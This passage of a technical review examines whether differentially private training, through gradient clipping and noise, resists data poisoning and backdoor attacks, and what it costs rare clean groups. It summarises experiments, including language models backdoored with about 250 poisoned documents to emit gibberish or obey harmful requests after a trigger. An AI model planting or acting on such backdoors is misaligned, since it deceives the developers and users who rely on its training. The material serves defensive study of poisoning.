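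The relevant comparison depends on the decision the developer faces. Someone who must train privately, perhaps because of regulation, needs to know how much an attacker can change the private model, and can learn this from the theorem. Someone considering private training only as protection against poisoning should compare it with ordinary training because, as Oprea and Jagielski point out, a misclassified input counts as an error whether poison or privacy caused it. Compared with ordinary training, objective perturbation was a bad defence against this attack.

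The broader claim that differential privacy itself is not a defence goes further than the experiment supports. Any private method must limit how much one example can influence the model. In this test, the scaled inputs already gave the ordinary model such a limit, so privacy could add only noise. Private training would impose a limit that an ordinary neural network lacks. Whether that counts as a benefit of privacy or of clipping depends partly on how the terms are defined.

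### Clipping without noise

Oprea and Jagielski also trained logistic regression on the same MNIST digits with DP-SGD's noise multiplier set to zero. They used the same attack and trained for 20 epochs with a batch size of 250 and a learning rate of 0.5.

Because every input has length 1, the length of an example's gradient equals the model's error on it, ignoring any intercept. Clipping at C = 0.4 therefore affects only examples whose labels the model considers less than 60% likely. When the model is confident in the target's correct label, each mislabelled copy has a gradient of length close to 1, so clipping at C = 0.4 gives five copies the combined weight of about two unclipped copies. Clipping at C = 0.1 gives them the weight of about half a copy.

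| C | Accuracy (95.7% without clipping) | Median V (quartiles) | Targets with V below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.67 (1.09 to 21.06) | Under 25% |
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 (0.01 to 5.00) | 45% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 (−0.50 to 2.08) | 60% |
| 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 (−0.57 to 3.50) | 50% |

Clipping did better than objective perturbation for a similar loss of accuracy. Clipping at C = 0.1 lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points and gave a median V of 1.95, while objective perturbation at ε = 2 lowered it by 2.8 points and gave a median V of 9.23. The two results aren't on exactly the same scale, however, because each experiment has its own undefended model. On the same two digits, that model's accuracy was 100% in the first experiment and 95.7% in this one.

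These results are weak evidence that clipping is a good defence. According to the appendix, this experiment used 20 targets, so clipping beat ordinary training on nine, 12 and ten of them at the three looser norms. Coin tosses would often give similar numbers. The tightest norm, which should restrain the poison most, had the worst score. It also reduced accuracy the most, and lost accuracy counts as vulnerability in V here too. As in the Purchase-100 runs, the learning rate stayed the same at every norm, so the model at C = 0.05 may not have finished learning.

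Friendly fire was low for most inputs. Even with the stricter threshold of T = 0.01, its median was zero at the three tightest norms and 0.03 at C = 0.4. At C = 0.05 the upper quartile was also zero, although accuracy had fallen by 7.7 points. Clipping may have seriously harmed fewer than a quarter of the inputs, which could lower accuracy without raising the upper quartile above zero.

### Backdoors in neural networks

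Oprea and Jagielski studied only small linear models and one simple attack. The best evidence that clipping alone can stop an attack on a neural network comes from an earlier experiment in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019). They changed four pixels in the corner of some MNIST images and labelled each image as the next digit, so a marked 3 was labelled 4. With 1% of the 60,000 training images poisoned, the backdoor worked on 97.12% of marked test images. Clipping at C = 1 without noise reduced this to 0.35% and lowered accuracy from 98.95% to 97.84%. Adding noise with multipliers from 0.005 to 0.1 made no further difference.

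Clipping worked just as well when 5% of the images (3,000) were poisoned, although DP-SGD failed at the same percentage in the Llama experiment. The labels may explain the difference. The Llama attacker gave every poisoned text the same label, so the poison gradients reinforced one another. Here the output the trigger should produce depends on the digit, so poisoned images from different classes push the model towards different outputs and their gradients should partly cancel.

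Jagielski and colleagues found a similar effect when they used poisoning to audit privacy. Their method trains many models with and without the poison and calculates the smallest ε that could account for the difference in behaviour. With clipping and no noise, the true ε is infinite, but an ordinary backdoor on FashionMNIST gave an estimate of at most 0.11 because clipping removed most of the attack's effect. They then designed poison to withstand clipping and so give a higher estimate. An attacker who expects clipping could do the same, so clipping that stops a standard backdoor may not stop an adapted one.

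### Cases where noise adds protection

Du and colleagues also found a task in which noise mattered more than clipping. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct images, on MNIST digits mixed with pictures of letters. Since the network should reconstruct unfamiliar images badly, a high loss marks an image as an outlier. A score of 100 means the loss separates letters from digits perfectly.

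| Share of letters | No defence | Clipping alone | Best result with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 (σ = 5) |
| 5% | 84.3 | 83.9 | 96.8 (σ = 5) |
| 10% | 72.2 | 77.8 | 97.1 (σ = 10) |

Clipping alone kept the network from learning to reconstruct letters when the training data contained few of them, but strong noise was needed when there were many. This is an imperfect test of resistance to an attack, because the network only has to reconstruct letters worse than digits, and noise can achieve that while making it worse at both. Oprea and Jagielski acknowledge that the result conflicts with their argument and suggest that noise may affect the training of large networks differently from that of linear models.

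Oprea and Jagielski also acknowledge contrary evidence from federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send model updates to a central server. The server can clip each update and add noise to the combined result. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) reports that clipping considerably limits known backdoors and that a little noise helps further. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), the backdoor's success rate fell from 26% with clipping alone to 14% with added noise in one task, and from 43% to about 35% on a collection of tweets. The noise was too weak to give participants reasonable privacy, so a formal guarantee can't explain the improvement. Oprea and Jagielski suspect an unexplained effect on optimisation, and caution that a few runs of a randomised algorithm are weak evidence.

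A recent experiment on language models shows a much larger difference between clipping with and without noise, though it measures memorisation rather than poisoning. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data between one and 50 times each. They gave the model the text that preceded each one and checked whether it produced the address or number. The three versions of training had the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, and both defended versions used C = 1.

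| Model | Copies | Ordinary training | Clipping alone | DP-SGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20 | 94.7% | 38.7% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 88.1% | 40.8% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 50 | 45.8% | About 45% | 0% |

Clipping delayed memorisation in two models but did not prevent it. With 50 copies, the clipped Llama model reproduced every address and number. In Gemma-3, clipping made recovery more likely. With noise, none of the four models reproduced any of them in 9,600 attempts. The formal guarantee can't explain this result when the number of copies is high, because for 50 copies at ε = 5 it allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to e²⁵⁰.

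Some of the protection came from the models learning less overall. On a task that asks how one sentence relates to another, noise lowered Llama's accuracy from 80.7% to 47.4% and VaultGemma's from 63.9% to 32.4%, which is no better than guessing among three answers. Gemma-2 is more convincing evidence of protection because its accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 73.8%. Noise that prevents a model from reproducing an address may not prevent a backdoor in a classifier, because reproducing an address requires a long run of correct characters, while the backdoor has to change only one answer. In the Llama sentiment experiment, about half of the attacks with 673 poisoned records succeeded even at ε = 1.

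### Other private methods

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) tested several private methods against backdoors in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* and dispute the claim that differential privacy is no defence. For CIFAR-10, they added a small patch to images from one class, changed their labels, and retrained the final layers of a pretrained network. When they increased the noise in DP-SGD at a fixed clipping norm of 1.2, both attack success and accuracy fell. The effect of the clipping norm was irregular and depended on the optimiser and learning rate. With 10% of the class poisoned, or about 1% of the training set, DP-SGD at ε = 2 kept attack success at or below 1% with an accuracy of 88.67%, compared with 91.24% for the model without poison defences.

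Oprea and Jagielski got their best results with PATE, which trains many "teacher" models on different parts of the data. The teachers vote on labels for another set of images, and a "student" model learns from those labels. Adding noise to the votes makes PATE private, but it worked best without noise, when the student learned only from images on which enough teachers agreed. This supports their view that the protection comes from robust components that private methods happen to contain.

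That account is harder to apply to another method, ALIBI, which doesn't clip gradients. ALIBI adds noise to the training labels and then estimates the true labels during training, which protects the privacy of the labels but not of the images. At ε = 2, it also kept attack success at or below 1%, with an accuracy of 89.53%, slightly above DP-SGD's. A private method without clipping can therefore be a useful defence. It is unclear whether ALIBI's protection against the attack comes from the noise or from estimating the true labels, which gives the model a way to discount a label that looks wrong.

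### The missing test of noise alone

None of these experiments tests DP-SGD's noise without its clipping against a poisoning attack. Even the "noise alone" tests on text classifiers apparently kept the clipping norm at 1. A complete comparison would need four versions of the same model, trained with neither clipping nor noise, with clipping only, with noise only, and with both.

*Inference and Interference* (2023) shows that such a test is practical. It compares image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with clipping alone, noise alone, both or neither. It measures accuracy, loss and gradient length, but does not study poisoning. With a noise multiplier of 2.4 and no clipping, the model reached the same final accuracy as with ordinary SGD. Clipping alone slowed training after the first few epochs, and the model trained with both performed worst.

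Noise alone would probably be a poor defence against long poison gradients. In the earlier example with 10,000 training examples, noise at σ = 1 outweighed the accumulated effect of one clipped poison gradient but not of ten. Without clipping, a single gradient ten times as long as C has the same effect as those ten. The noise can hide an example's effect only because clipping has limited it, so the benefits of noise and clipping don't simply add up, and some of the protection may come from combining them.

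Researchers could also repeat the objective perturbation experiment with deep networks. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (2023) describes private training for Lipschitz networks, which are designed to limit how quickly the output can change. This bounds the gradients without clipping each one. Researchers could train such a network with and without noise while keeping the limit on each example the same, as Oprea and Jagielski did for logistic regression. If they reported the loss on each target after training on clean data as well as poisoned data, they could separate the harm done by the noise from the harm done by the attack.

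## What clipping does to rare clean examples

A model may fit an example badly because the example is poisoned, comes from a small group, is unusually hard, or was mislabelled by accident. DP-SGD clips the large gradients from all of these examples by the same rule, so much of the harm from the defence falls on clean examples that resemble poison.

### Clean examples with long gradients

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, ranked training images by the average size of the network's error on them early in training, which closely tracks the length of the gradient. The highest-ranked images tended to be outliers of their class, show odd angles or backgrounds, or have doubtful labels. Images with long gradients were also the most useful. A network trained on only the higher-ranked half of CIFAR-10 was as accurate as one trained on all of it.

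Useful and harmful examples lie next to each other in this ranking, and no single gradient length separated them in experiments by Paul and colleagues. When they kept only 40% of the images, the best selection left out about 500 of the highest-scoring ones. It left out more after they randomised 10% of the labels.

Gradient length becomes even less informative about which labels are wrong once a network has memorised them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with labelling mistakes made by real annotators, until the networks had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels. Given one wrongly and one correctly labelled image, gradient length then identified the wrongly labelled one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score that ignored length and used only how the gradient was spread over the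 parameters succeeded about 95% of the time. Clipping changes a gradient's length but keeps this more informative pattern.

### How much pull each group loses

Suppose a batch contains 95 common examples with gradients of length 0.05 and five rare clean examples with gradients of length 0.6, and that the gradients within each group point the same way. In logistic regression with inputs of length 1, these lengths mean the model gives the correct label a probability of 95% for the common examples and 40% for the rare ones.

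Before clipping, the gradients of the common examples add up to 4.75 and those of the rare examples to 3. Clipping at C = 0.1 leaves the common total unchanged but cuts the rare total by 83%, to 0.5. Five poisoned examples with gradients of length 0.95 would have their total cut by 89%, from 4.75 to 0.5, the same as the rare group's total after clipping.

How clipping affects learning on the rare examples depends on the directions of the gradients. If the rare and common gradients are at right angles, the model still learns the rare examples, but at first only a sixth as fast as it would without clipping. If they push shared parameters in opposite directions, the model improves on the common examples at the expense of the rare ones until the two groups' total gradients balance. This happens when the common gradients have shrunk to about 0.005 with clipping, compared with about 0.03 without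 it.

Noise adds to the problem. At σ = 1, its standard deviation in any given direction is 0.1, so the rare total is five times the noise and the common total is 47.5 times. Raising C to 0.6 would leave the rare group's gradients unclipped, but it would also raise the noise to 0.6. The rare total would still be five times the noise, while the common total would fall to eight times. At a fixed σ, looser clipping therefore doesn't help the rare group stand out from the noise.

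A clipping norm that follows the median gradient would be 0.05 here. Every example would then count equally, and the rare group would supply 5% of the total pull instead of 39%. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) proposes a minimum value for an adaptive C to preserve the gradients of minority groups. Raising that minimum would also let each poisoned example contribute more.

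### The first evidence of unequal accuracy loss

*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019) was the first paper to show that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. As part of that work, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested clipping and noise, separately and together, on a rare clean class. They cut the number of 8s in the MNIST training set from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits at about 6,000 each. They then trained a small convolutional network with C = 1 and σ = 0.8, which gave ε = 6.23.

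Accuracy on the 8s was 97% with ordinary training, 93% with clipping alone, 93% with noise alone and 77% with both. On the 2s, using both lowered accuracy only from 99% to 98%. With noise alone, the 8s' gradients were long enough to outweigh the noise. With clipping alone, the shortened gradients could still add up over many steps. With both, each of the two or three 8s in a typical batch contributed a gradient of length at most 1, while the noise was about that large in every direction. Before clipping, the average gradient of the 8s reached a length of 170 and was still 110 after 60 epochs, so the network was far from fitting them.

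The 500 images of the digit 8 made up 0.9% of the training data. In the Llama sentiment experiment, about half the attacks succeeded despite DP-SGD when poison made up 1% of the data. The models and tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that private training can badly harm a small clean group without reliably stopping an attack that uses a similar share of the data.

Overall accuracy can hide such harm. If 8s were as rare in use as in this training set, losing 20 points on them would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The accuracy losses in the poisoning tests are also mostly overall averages, although friendly fire is measured on individual inputs.

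Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in larger models:

| Task | Training data | Result with DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from photographs | 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces | Accuracy fell more on darker-skinned faces |
| Sentiment of tweets | 60,000 in Standard American English, 1,000 in African-American English | Almost perfect on the first group, much larger drop on the second |
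| Type of plant or animal | 60,000 images in eight classes, the largest with 20,574 and the smallest with 1,119 | Close to the ordinary model on large classes, much worse on small ones |

Group size only partly explained the loss of accuracy. Reptiles were a fairly small class in the nature photographs, yet the private model recognised them well. In an age classifier with 72 groups defined by age, gender and skin colour, private training reduced accuracy most for the groups that the ordinary model already classified poorly.

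Later results were more mixed. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups in each of six datasets at ε = 5. DP-SGD lowered overall accuracy on all six, but significantly widened the accuracy gap between the groups on only four. Choosing the learning rate and other settings for private training raised accuracy every time. It also narrowed the gap on three datasets and removed the extra disparity on one. Poor settings therefore explain only part of the unequal loss.

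### Why the usual remedy weakens the defence

Clipping changes both the length and the direction of a batch's total gradient. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2022) separated the two effects on MNIST, again with few 8s and without noise. One network took steps in the original direction with the clipped length, and the other took steps in the clipped direction with the original length. Accuracy on the 8s was 93.5% for the first network and 84.1% for the second, while accuracy on the 2s was 99.0% and 96.8%.

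The change of direction did more harm than the shorter steps because a higher learning rate can make up for the shortening, while steps in the wrong direction favour the common group throughout training. In the example above, with the two groups' gradients at right angles, the total gradient points 32 degrees away from the common group's direction before clipping and six degrees away afterwards.

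Esipova and colleagues therefore adapted a method that multiplies all gradients by the same factor, small enough to bring them below the limit. This preserves the balance between common and rare examples, but also between clean and poisoned ones, so a poison gradient 19 times as long as a clean one stays 19 times as long. Gradient shaping works by changing that balance, so this method loses the protection that clipping provides. The fairness benefit was also unreliable. When Demelius and colleagues tuned both methods, the alternative narrowed the accuracy gap on only two of the six datasets.

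### What theory predicts for two-layer networks

Xu and Chen (2026) analysed the unequal loss mathematically in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*. Earlier proofs usually required smooth or convex loss functions, which rules out most neural networks. Xu and Chen studied a small convolutional network with one trained layer and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs.

The proof uses highly simplified data. Each input has two patches: one contains a feature that identifies the input's class, and the other contains random noise. Each of the two classes has a common feature and a rare one, and all four features are at right angles to one another. The proof also assumes large batches, a small learning rate, features that are strong compared with both the patch noise and the privacy noise, and a model that never reaches zero loss on any test example.

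Under these assumptions, Xu and Chen proved an upper limit on the test loss of each group. One part of the limit shrinks as training continues and another shrinks as the dataset grows. The part caused by privacy noise is proportional to

1 / (Λ · γ · F)

Here γ is the group's share of the data. F is the feature-to-noise ratio, which is the length of the group's feature divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise. The clipping factor Λ is C divided by the sum of the feature's length and the typical length of the noise patch. A group therefore has a higher limit if it is small, has a weak feature or is severely clipped.

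In their synthetic experiment, the most common group made up 44% of the data and had a feature of length 4, while the rarest made up 11% and had a feature of length 0.5. With these values, the formula gives a privacy term about 13 times as large for the rarest group as for the most common one. In the experiment, groups with stronger features had lower test loss, and the gaps widened as the noise increased.

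A higher upper limit doesn't by itself prove a higher loss, but Xu and Chen also proved a lower limit on the expected loss, with a privacy term that grows as γ and F shrink. Together, the two limits make a stronger case that the loss rises. However, Λ depends on the size of the input, not on how badly the model currently fits it. The theorem therefore accounts for groups that are small or have weak features, but not for the feedback seen with the 8s, where poor fit leads to more clipping, which keeps the fit poor.

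#### Altered test inputs are a different threat

Xu and Chen also studied attackers who leave the training data alone and make small changes to a test input so that the finished model misclassifies it. Resistance to such changes is usually called adversarial robustness. A model can have it without being resistant to poisoning, or the reverse. (A backdoor attacker also alters test inputs, but only after poisoning the training data.)

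A proven upper limit on the loss under such an attack includes an extra term that grows with the privacy noise and the number of training steps. The noise makes the network's weights larger and causes it to learn patterns unrelated to the class, so a small change to the input can shift the output further. In the synthetic experiment, more noise made some groups more vulnerable, but not all.

One MNIST experiment at ε = 3 made the digits smaller by adding blank borders to the images and shrinking them back to their original size. With the widest border, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on images that weren't attacked and from 95% to 1% on attacked ones. Small digits are harder for any model, and the published figures cover only private models, so they don't show how much of the fall is due to privacy. The training data were clean, so these results don't contradict the evidence that DP-SGD can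 stop a backdoor.

### Using poor fit to detect poison

Du and colleagues used the same effect to find unusual examples. If private training keeps a model from fitting these examples, their loss stays high, and a developer can find them by sorting the training set by loss. Du and colleagues note that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described this effect.

They tested the idea on the MNIST backdoor that relabels each marked digit as the next digit. The table shows how well loss separated poisoned images from clean ones, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores about the percentage of images that are poisoned.

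| Share of poison | Ordinary training | Clipping alone (C = 1) | Best result with noise (C = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 73.0 | 91.2 | 92.6 |
| 1% | 27.0 | 92.1 | 95.1 |
| 5% | 14.9 | 95.3 | 95.4 |

With ordinary training, detection became harder as the amount of poison increased, because the network learned the backdoor and its loss on the poisoned images fell. Clipping prevented this, and adding noise improved the ranking only slightly.

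Du and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the gap between the loss on outliers and the loss on normal data. The bound shrinks as ε or the number of outliers grows, which fits their finding that more outliers call for more noise. With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, it is above zero only if ε is below about 0.0015. It therefore guarantees little about realistic training, and the support for the method comes from the experiments.

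Rare clean examples also have high loss, so some of them are flagged as poisoned. With 600 poisoned images among 60,000, wrongly flagging just 1% of the clean ones would add 594 false alarms. Du and colleagues didn't examine which clean images ranked highest. Xu and Chen's private MNIST model misclassified many badly written digits, which are likely candidates for false alarms.

The false alarms are easier to see in their test on computer system logs. A network learned the normal order of log messages and flagged sequences to which it gave a low probability. The best published version without privacy missed 619 of 16,838 abnormal sessions and wrongly flagged 833 normal ones. With DP-SGD at σ = 0.25, it missed 123 but wrongly flagged 1,040. At σ = 1, it missed 383 and wrongly flagged 762, both fewer than without privacy. Noise also lowered the probability that the model gave to some normal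 messages, so the detector needed a more lenient threshold.

Flagging a clean example does less harm than clipping it if someone checks the flagged examples. An administrator can recognise an unusual but normal log and return it to the training data, as Du and colleagues suggest. DP-SGD shortens the gradient of a rare clean example without any such review. Du and colleagues also caution that a group making up 10% of the data may be a pattern the model should learn.

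Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, ranked examples by the smallest ε at which private models classified them reliably, and compared this ranking with four others, such as how far an image must change before its predicted class does. By examining where the rankings disagreed, they could separate rare but valid types of image from ambiguous or mislabelled ones that ordinary models had memorised. After they removed the misleading examples, models trained only on outliers were considerably more accurate than models trained on the same number of typical examples. Discarding every example that a private model fails to fit would therefore remove valuable data.

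### The accuracy cost of meaningful privacy

Rare groups lose most when clipping and noise act together, and a strong privacy guarantee needs a lot of noise. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, calculated a minimum. They consider an adversary who sees every noisy update and tries to tell whether a certain example was in the training data. The adversary can make two kinds of error, a false alarm or a miss, and with pure guessing the two rates add up to 1. The separation κ measures how far the best adversary can get from guessing, so a small κ means strong privacy. For one pass through the data in M shuffled batches, they proved that at least one of the following must hold:

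σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)  or  κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M is 390 and the noise threshold is 0.29. With less noise than that, κ is at least 0.31, so an adversary can bring both error rates down to about 28%, compared with 50% for guessing. The threshold falls very slowly as datasets grow, and would still be about 0.17 for 5.8 billion images in batches of 256. A similar result holds when the algorithm draws each batch independently, as in standard DP-SGD.

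Ertan and van Dijk then trained models with noise exactly at the threshold. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, accuracy after 25 epochs was 43.4%, compared with 82.2% for ordinary training. With batches of 512, the gap was smaller, at 61.9% against 79.5%. For a language model with 136 million parameters, trained to sort news articles by topic, the noise lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 82.6%. This noise also provided almost no formal privacy. In the CIFAR-10 run with batches of 128, ε was at least 19.5 after one epoch and 219 after 25, so a guarantee in the usual range below 10 would need still more noise.

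These figures probably overstate the unavoidable loss of accuracy, because Ertan and van Dijk reused optimiser settings chosen for ordinary training in the private runs. Pretraining on public data can help much more. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) reports 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at ε = 0.5 with extra pretraining data. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) came within a few percent of the best non-private accuracy on four datasets. The gaps between demographic groups were no larger for their private medical classifiers than for non-private ones.

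Such gains depend on how closely the public data resemble the private data. When Xu and Chen rotated the CIFAR-10 images used for private fine-tuning and testing by 67.5 degrees, a pretrained network's accuracy fell from 91% to 37%. Rare groups may benefit least if the public data contain few examples like them.

A developer who wants only protection against poisoning doesn't need to meet Ertan and van Dijk's threshold, because clipping with little or no noise stopped several of the attacks. This avoids most of the accuracy loss, but rare groups still lose more than others. In the two MNIST experiments, clipping alone lowered overall accuracy by about one point in Du and colleagues' network and lowered accuracy on the rare 8s by four points in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's.

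## Proofs that a private learner limits a small number of poisoned examples

Clipping without noise stopped several attacks in experiments, but a new attack might still succeed. Adding noise lets a developer prove a limit on the effect of any attack. The limit is strong when the attacker changes only a few examples, but it weakens exponentially as the number of changed examples grows.

### The limit on the attacker's expected cost

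Ma, Zhu and Hsu proved the basic result in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. Their attacker can alter, add or delete up to k training examples. The attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the distribution of its noise, but not the noise it will draw in a particular run. The attacker tries to minimize a cost function, which measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. For example, to get a certain photograph classified as a fish, the attacker could use the model's loss on that photograph with the label "fish".

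Because the learner is random, the attacker can aim only at the expected cost, which is the average over all the noise the learner might draw. Let J(D) be the expected cost after training on the clean data D, and J(D′) the expected cost after training on a poisoned version D′ with at most k changes. If the learner is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, and the cost is never negative, then

J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D)

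At ε = 0.1, for example, no choice of ten changed examples can bring the expected cost below 37% of its clean value. Oprea and Jagielski found that the noise can do harm by itself, but the limit doesn't include that harm because both costs are for private models.

#### Changing one example at a time

Suppose first that D and D′ differ in one example. Take any threshold a and consider all the models whose cost is above it. These models form a set of possible outcomes, so the definition of differential privacy applies to them:

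Pr[cost > a after training on D] ≤ e^ε · Pr[cost > a after training on D′]

The expected value of a nonnegative quantity is the sum (strictly, the integral) of these probabilities over all thresholds from zero up. For example, if the cost can only be 0, 1 or 2, its expected value is the chance that it is at least 1 plus the chance that it is 2. Since the inequality holds at every threshold, it also holds for the totals, so J(D) ≤ e^ε · J(D′). Dividing by e^ε gives the theorem for k = 1.

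The proof breaks the attacker's k changes into a sequence of single-example changes, with k − 1 intermediate datasets between D and D′. The learner never trains on these intermediate datasets. Each dataset differs from the previous one in a single example, so the expected cost after each change is at least e^(−ε) times what it was before. After k changes, it is at least e^(−kε) times the original.

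The same chain of single changes gives group privacy, which extends the guarantee from one example to k. If an outcome has probability p after clean training, changing k examples can raise that probability to at most e^(kε) · p.

#### Two limits on attack success

Suppose a private model misclassifies the target 1% of the time after clean training. Group privacy limits the attacker's success rate to e^(kε) · 1%. It also keeps the chance of a correct prediction from falling below e^(−kε) · 99%. The defender can use whichever limit is tighter.

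At ε = 1, the guarantee is strong against one poisoned example but almost useless against five. The attack can succeed at most 2.7% of the time with one example, 20% with three and 55% with four. With five, the first limit exceeds 100% and the second allows a success rate of up to 99.3%.

### The number of examples an attacker needs

Rearranging the theorem gives the smallest number of changes that could reduce the expected cost by a factor of τ:

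k ≥ (1/ε) · ln τ

To achieve a tenfold reduction, the attacker needs at least 24 examples at ε = 0.1 and three at ε = 1, since ln 10 is about 2.303. The table gives the minimum for other cases.

| ε | Tenfold reduction | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 47 | 70 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so the minimum at ε = 1 is three poisoned examples whether the learner trains on a thousand examples or a billion. A larger dataset helps indirectly, because it lets the developer reach a smaller ε with less loss of accuracy.

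#### What δ adds

DP-SGD satisfies only the weaker form of differential privacy, with δ above zero. The additive term allows a single change to remove up to δ of the probability of a very costly outcome. If costs had no upper limit, even a tiny δ could then remove any amount of expected cost, so Ma, Zhu and Hsu assume that the cost never exceeds a maximum B. After k changes, the limit becomes

J(D′) ≥ e^(−kε) · (J(D) + s) − s, where s = Bδ / (e^ε − 1)

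or zero if the right-hand side is negative. With δ = 0, the expected cost could shrink but never reach zero. With δ above zero, the theorem no longer excludes an expected cost of zero once k is large enough. For a maximum cost of 1, a clean cost of 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this happens at 12 changes for ε = 1 and at 86 for ε = 0.1.

The group privacy formula also gains a second term. Jagielski and colleagues give the full formula as e^(kε) · p + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). The second term grows with k almost as fast as the first, and it applies even to outcomes that clean training would never produce.

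### Attacks on two private learners

The theorem limits what an attacker could achieve but doesn't show that any attack comes close to the limit. Ma, Zhu and Hsu therefore designed attacks on logistic regression and on ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. They made private versions of each with objective perturbation, which Oprea and Jagielski also tested, and with output perturbation, which trains as usual and adds noise to the finished weights. Their attack selects k influential training examples and adjusts them by gradient descent to lower the expected cost.

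On 317 artificial data points at ε = 0.1, the attacks became more effective as k rose from 20 to 100. In one version, the attacker wanted the model to fit labels the attacker had chosen. The expected cost was 0.49 with ten changed points and 0.32 when the attacker could change all 317. The theorem would allow 317 changes to reduce the cost to about 10⁻¹⁴ of the clean cost, so the attack fell far short of the limit.

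They also attacked models trained on real data. One model used six measurements from each of 310 orthopaedic patients to predict whether a vertebra was abnormal, again at ε = 0.1. The attacker wanted the model to classify ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal. Under both private methods, the attack reduced the expected loss, measured against the attacker's desired labels, below 0.69, the loss from giving each answer a probability of 50%. The other model was trained on 1,598 red wines to predict their ratings at ε = 1, and the attacker wanted a poor wine to get a high rating. Changing 100 wines, or 6.3% of the data, substantially reduced the loss measured against that high rating under both methods.

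The shorter version of *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* concludes from the gap between attack and theorem that privacy seems to protect much better in practice than in theory. The full version gives two possible reasons: the proof uses only the definition of privacy and ignores how the learner works, and a better attack might exist. The first reason surely accounts for some of the gap, because these learners penalise large weights, so their loss stays above zero even on data the attacker designed completely.

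### Language models and 250 poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs hardly changes with the size of the model or dataset. A guarantee that covers a handful of examples would be useful if attacks on large models instead needed a fixed share of the training data, since even a small share would mean millions of documents and make the attack easier to notice.

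They pretrained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained half of the models on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the others on half or double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

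Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This fits the earlier account of feature insertion, in which clean examples barely counteract the trigger because they don't contain it.

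They also trained a backdoor into a 6.9-billion-parameter model during continued pretraining, which switched its output from English to German. When they packed many poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. If so, a few hundred documents spread across separate batches are an efficient attack, and clipping limits each document's contribution without reducing the number of those steps.

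Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors, but not whether backdoors from pretraining survive later safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

#### The guarantee of a privately pretrained model

The largest model in those experiments is 13 times the size of *VaultGemma*, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google pretrained with differential privacy. *VaultGemma*'s guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If each of 250 poisoned examples counted as one change, the factor in the group privacy formula would be e^(250 · 2) = e^500, or about 10²¹⁷. A probability can't exceed 1, so this limit rules out nothing.

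The guarantee is weaker still, because it covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than one document. The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, so each would span about 2.6 sequences on average, and 250 documents would span about 660. VaultGemma's training mixture also repeated some documents up to seven times, and each repetition counts separately. Adding a document can also change other sequences, because the developers joined documents before cutting the text into sequences of equal length.

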